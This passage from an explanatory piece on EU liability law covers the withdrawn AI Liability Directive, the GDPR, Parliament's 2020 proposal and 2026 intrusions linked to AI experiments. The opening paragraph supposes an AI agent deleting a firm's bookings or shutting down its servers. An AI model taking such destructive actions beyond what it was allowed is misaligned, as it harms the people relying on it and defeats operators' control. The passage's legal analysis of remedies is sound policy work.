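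The directive would have done little for the travel company's customers. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and a booking agent is not one. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption of causation would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The GDPR already gives the customers a better claim, because the company has to prove that its security was adequate. The directive's withdrawal mattered more for businesses and for people with no data protection claim. If an agent deleted a firm's bookings or shut down its servers, the firm would have to rely on national negligence law. The new Product Liability Directive would not help, because it compensates only individuals.

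The intrusions of 2026 revived the subject. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when developers' experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said repeatedly in October that the AI Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents. The Act lets regulators investigate and fine developers, but it gives a company in Hugging Face's position no right to compensation.

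The Parliament had asked for much more in 2020. It wanted operators of high-risk AI to be strictly liable and required to carry insurance, with compensation capped at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for other losses. The caps would have made the risk easier to insure. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not proposed a replacement for the withdrawn directive.
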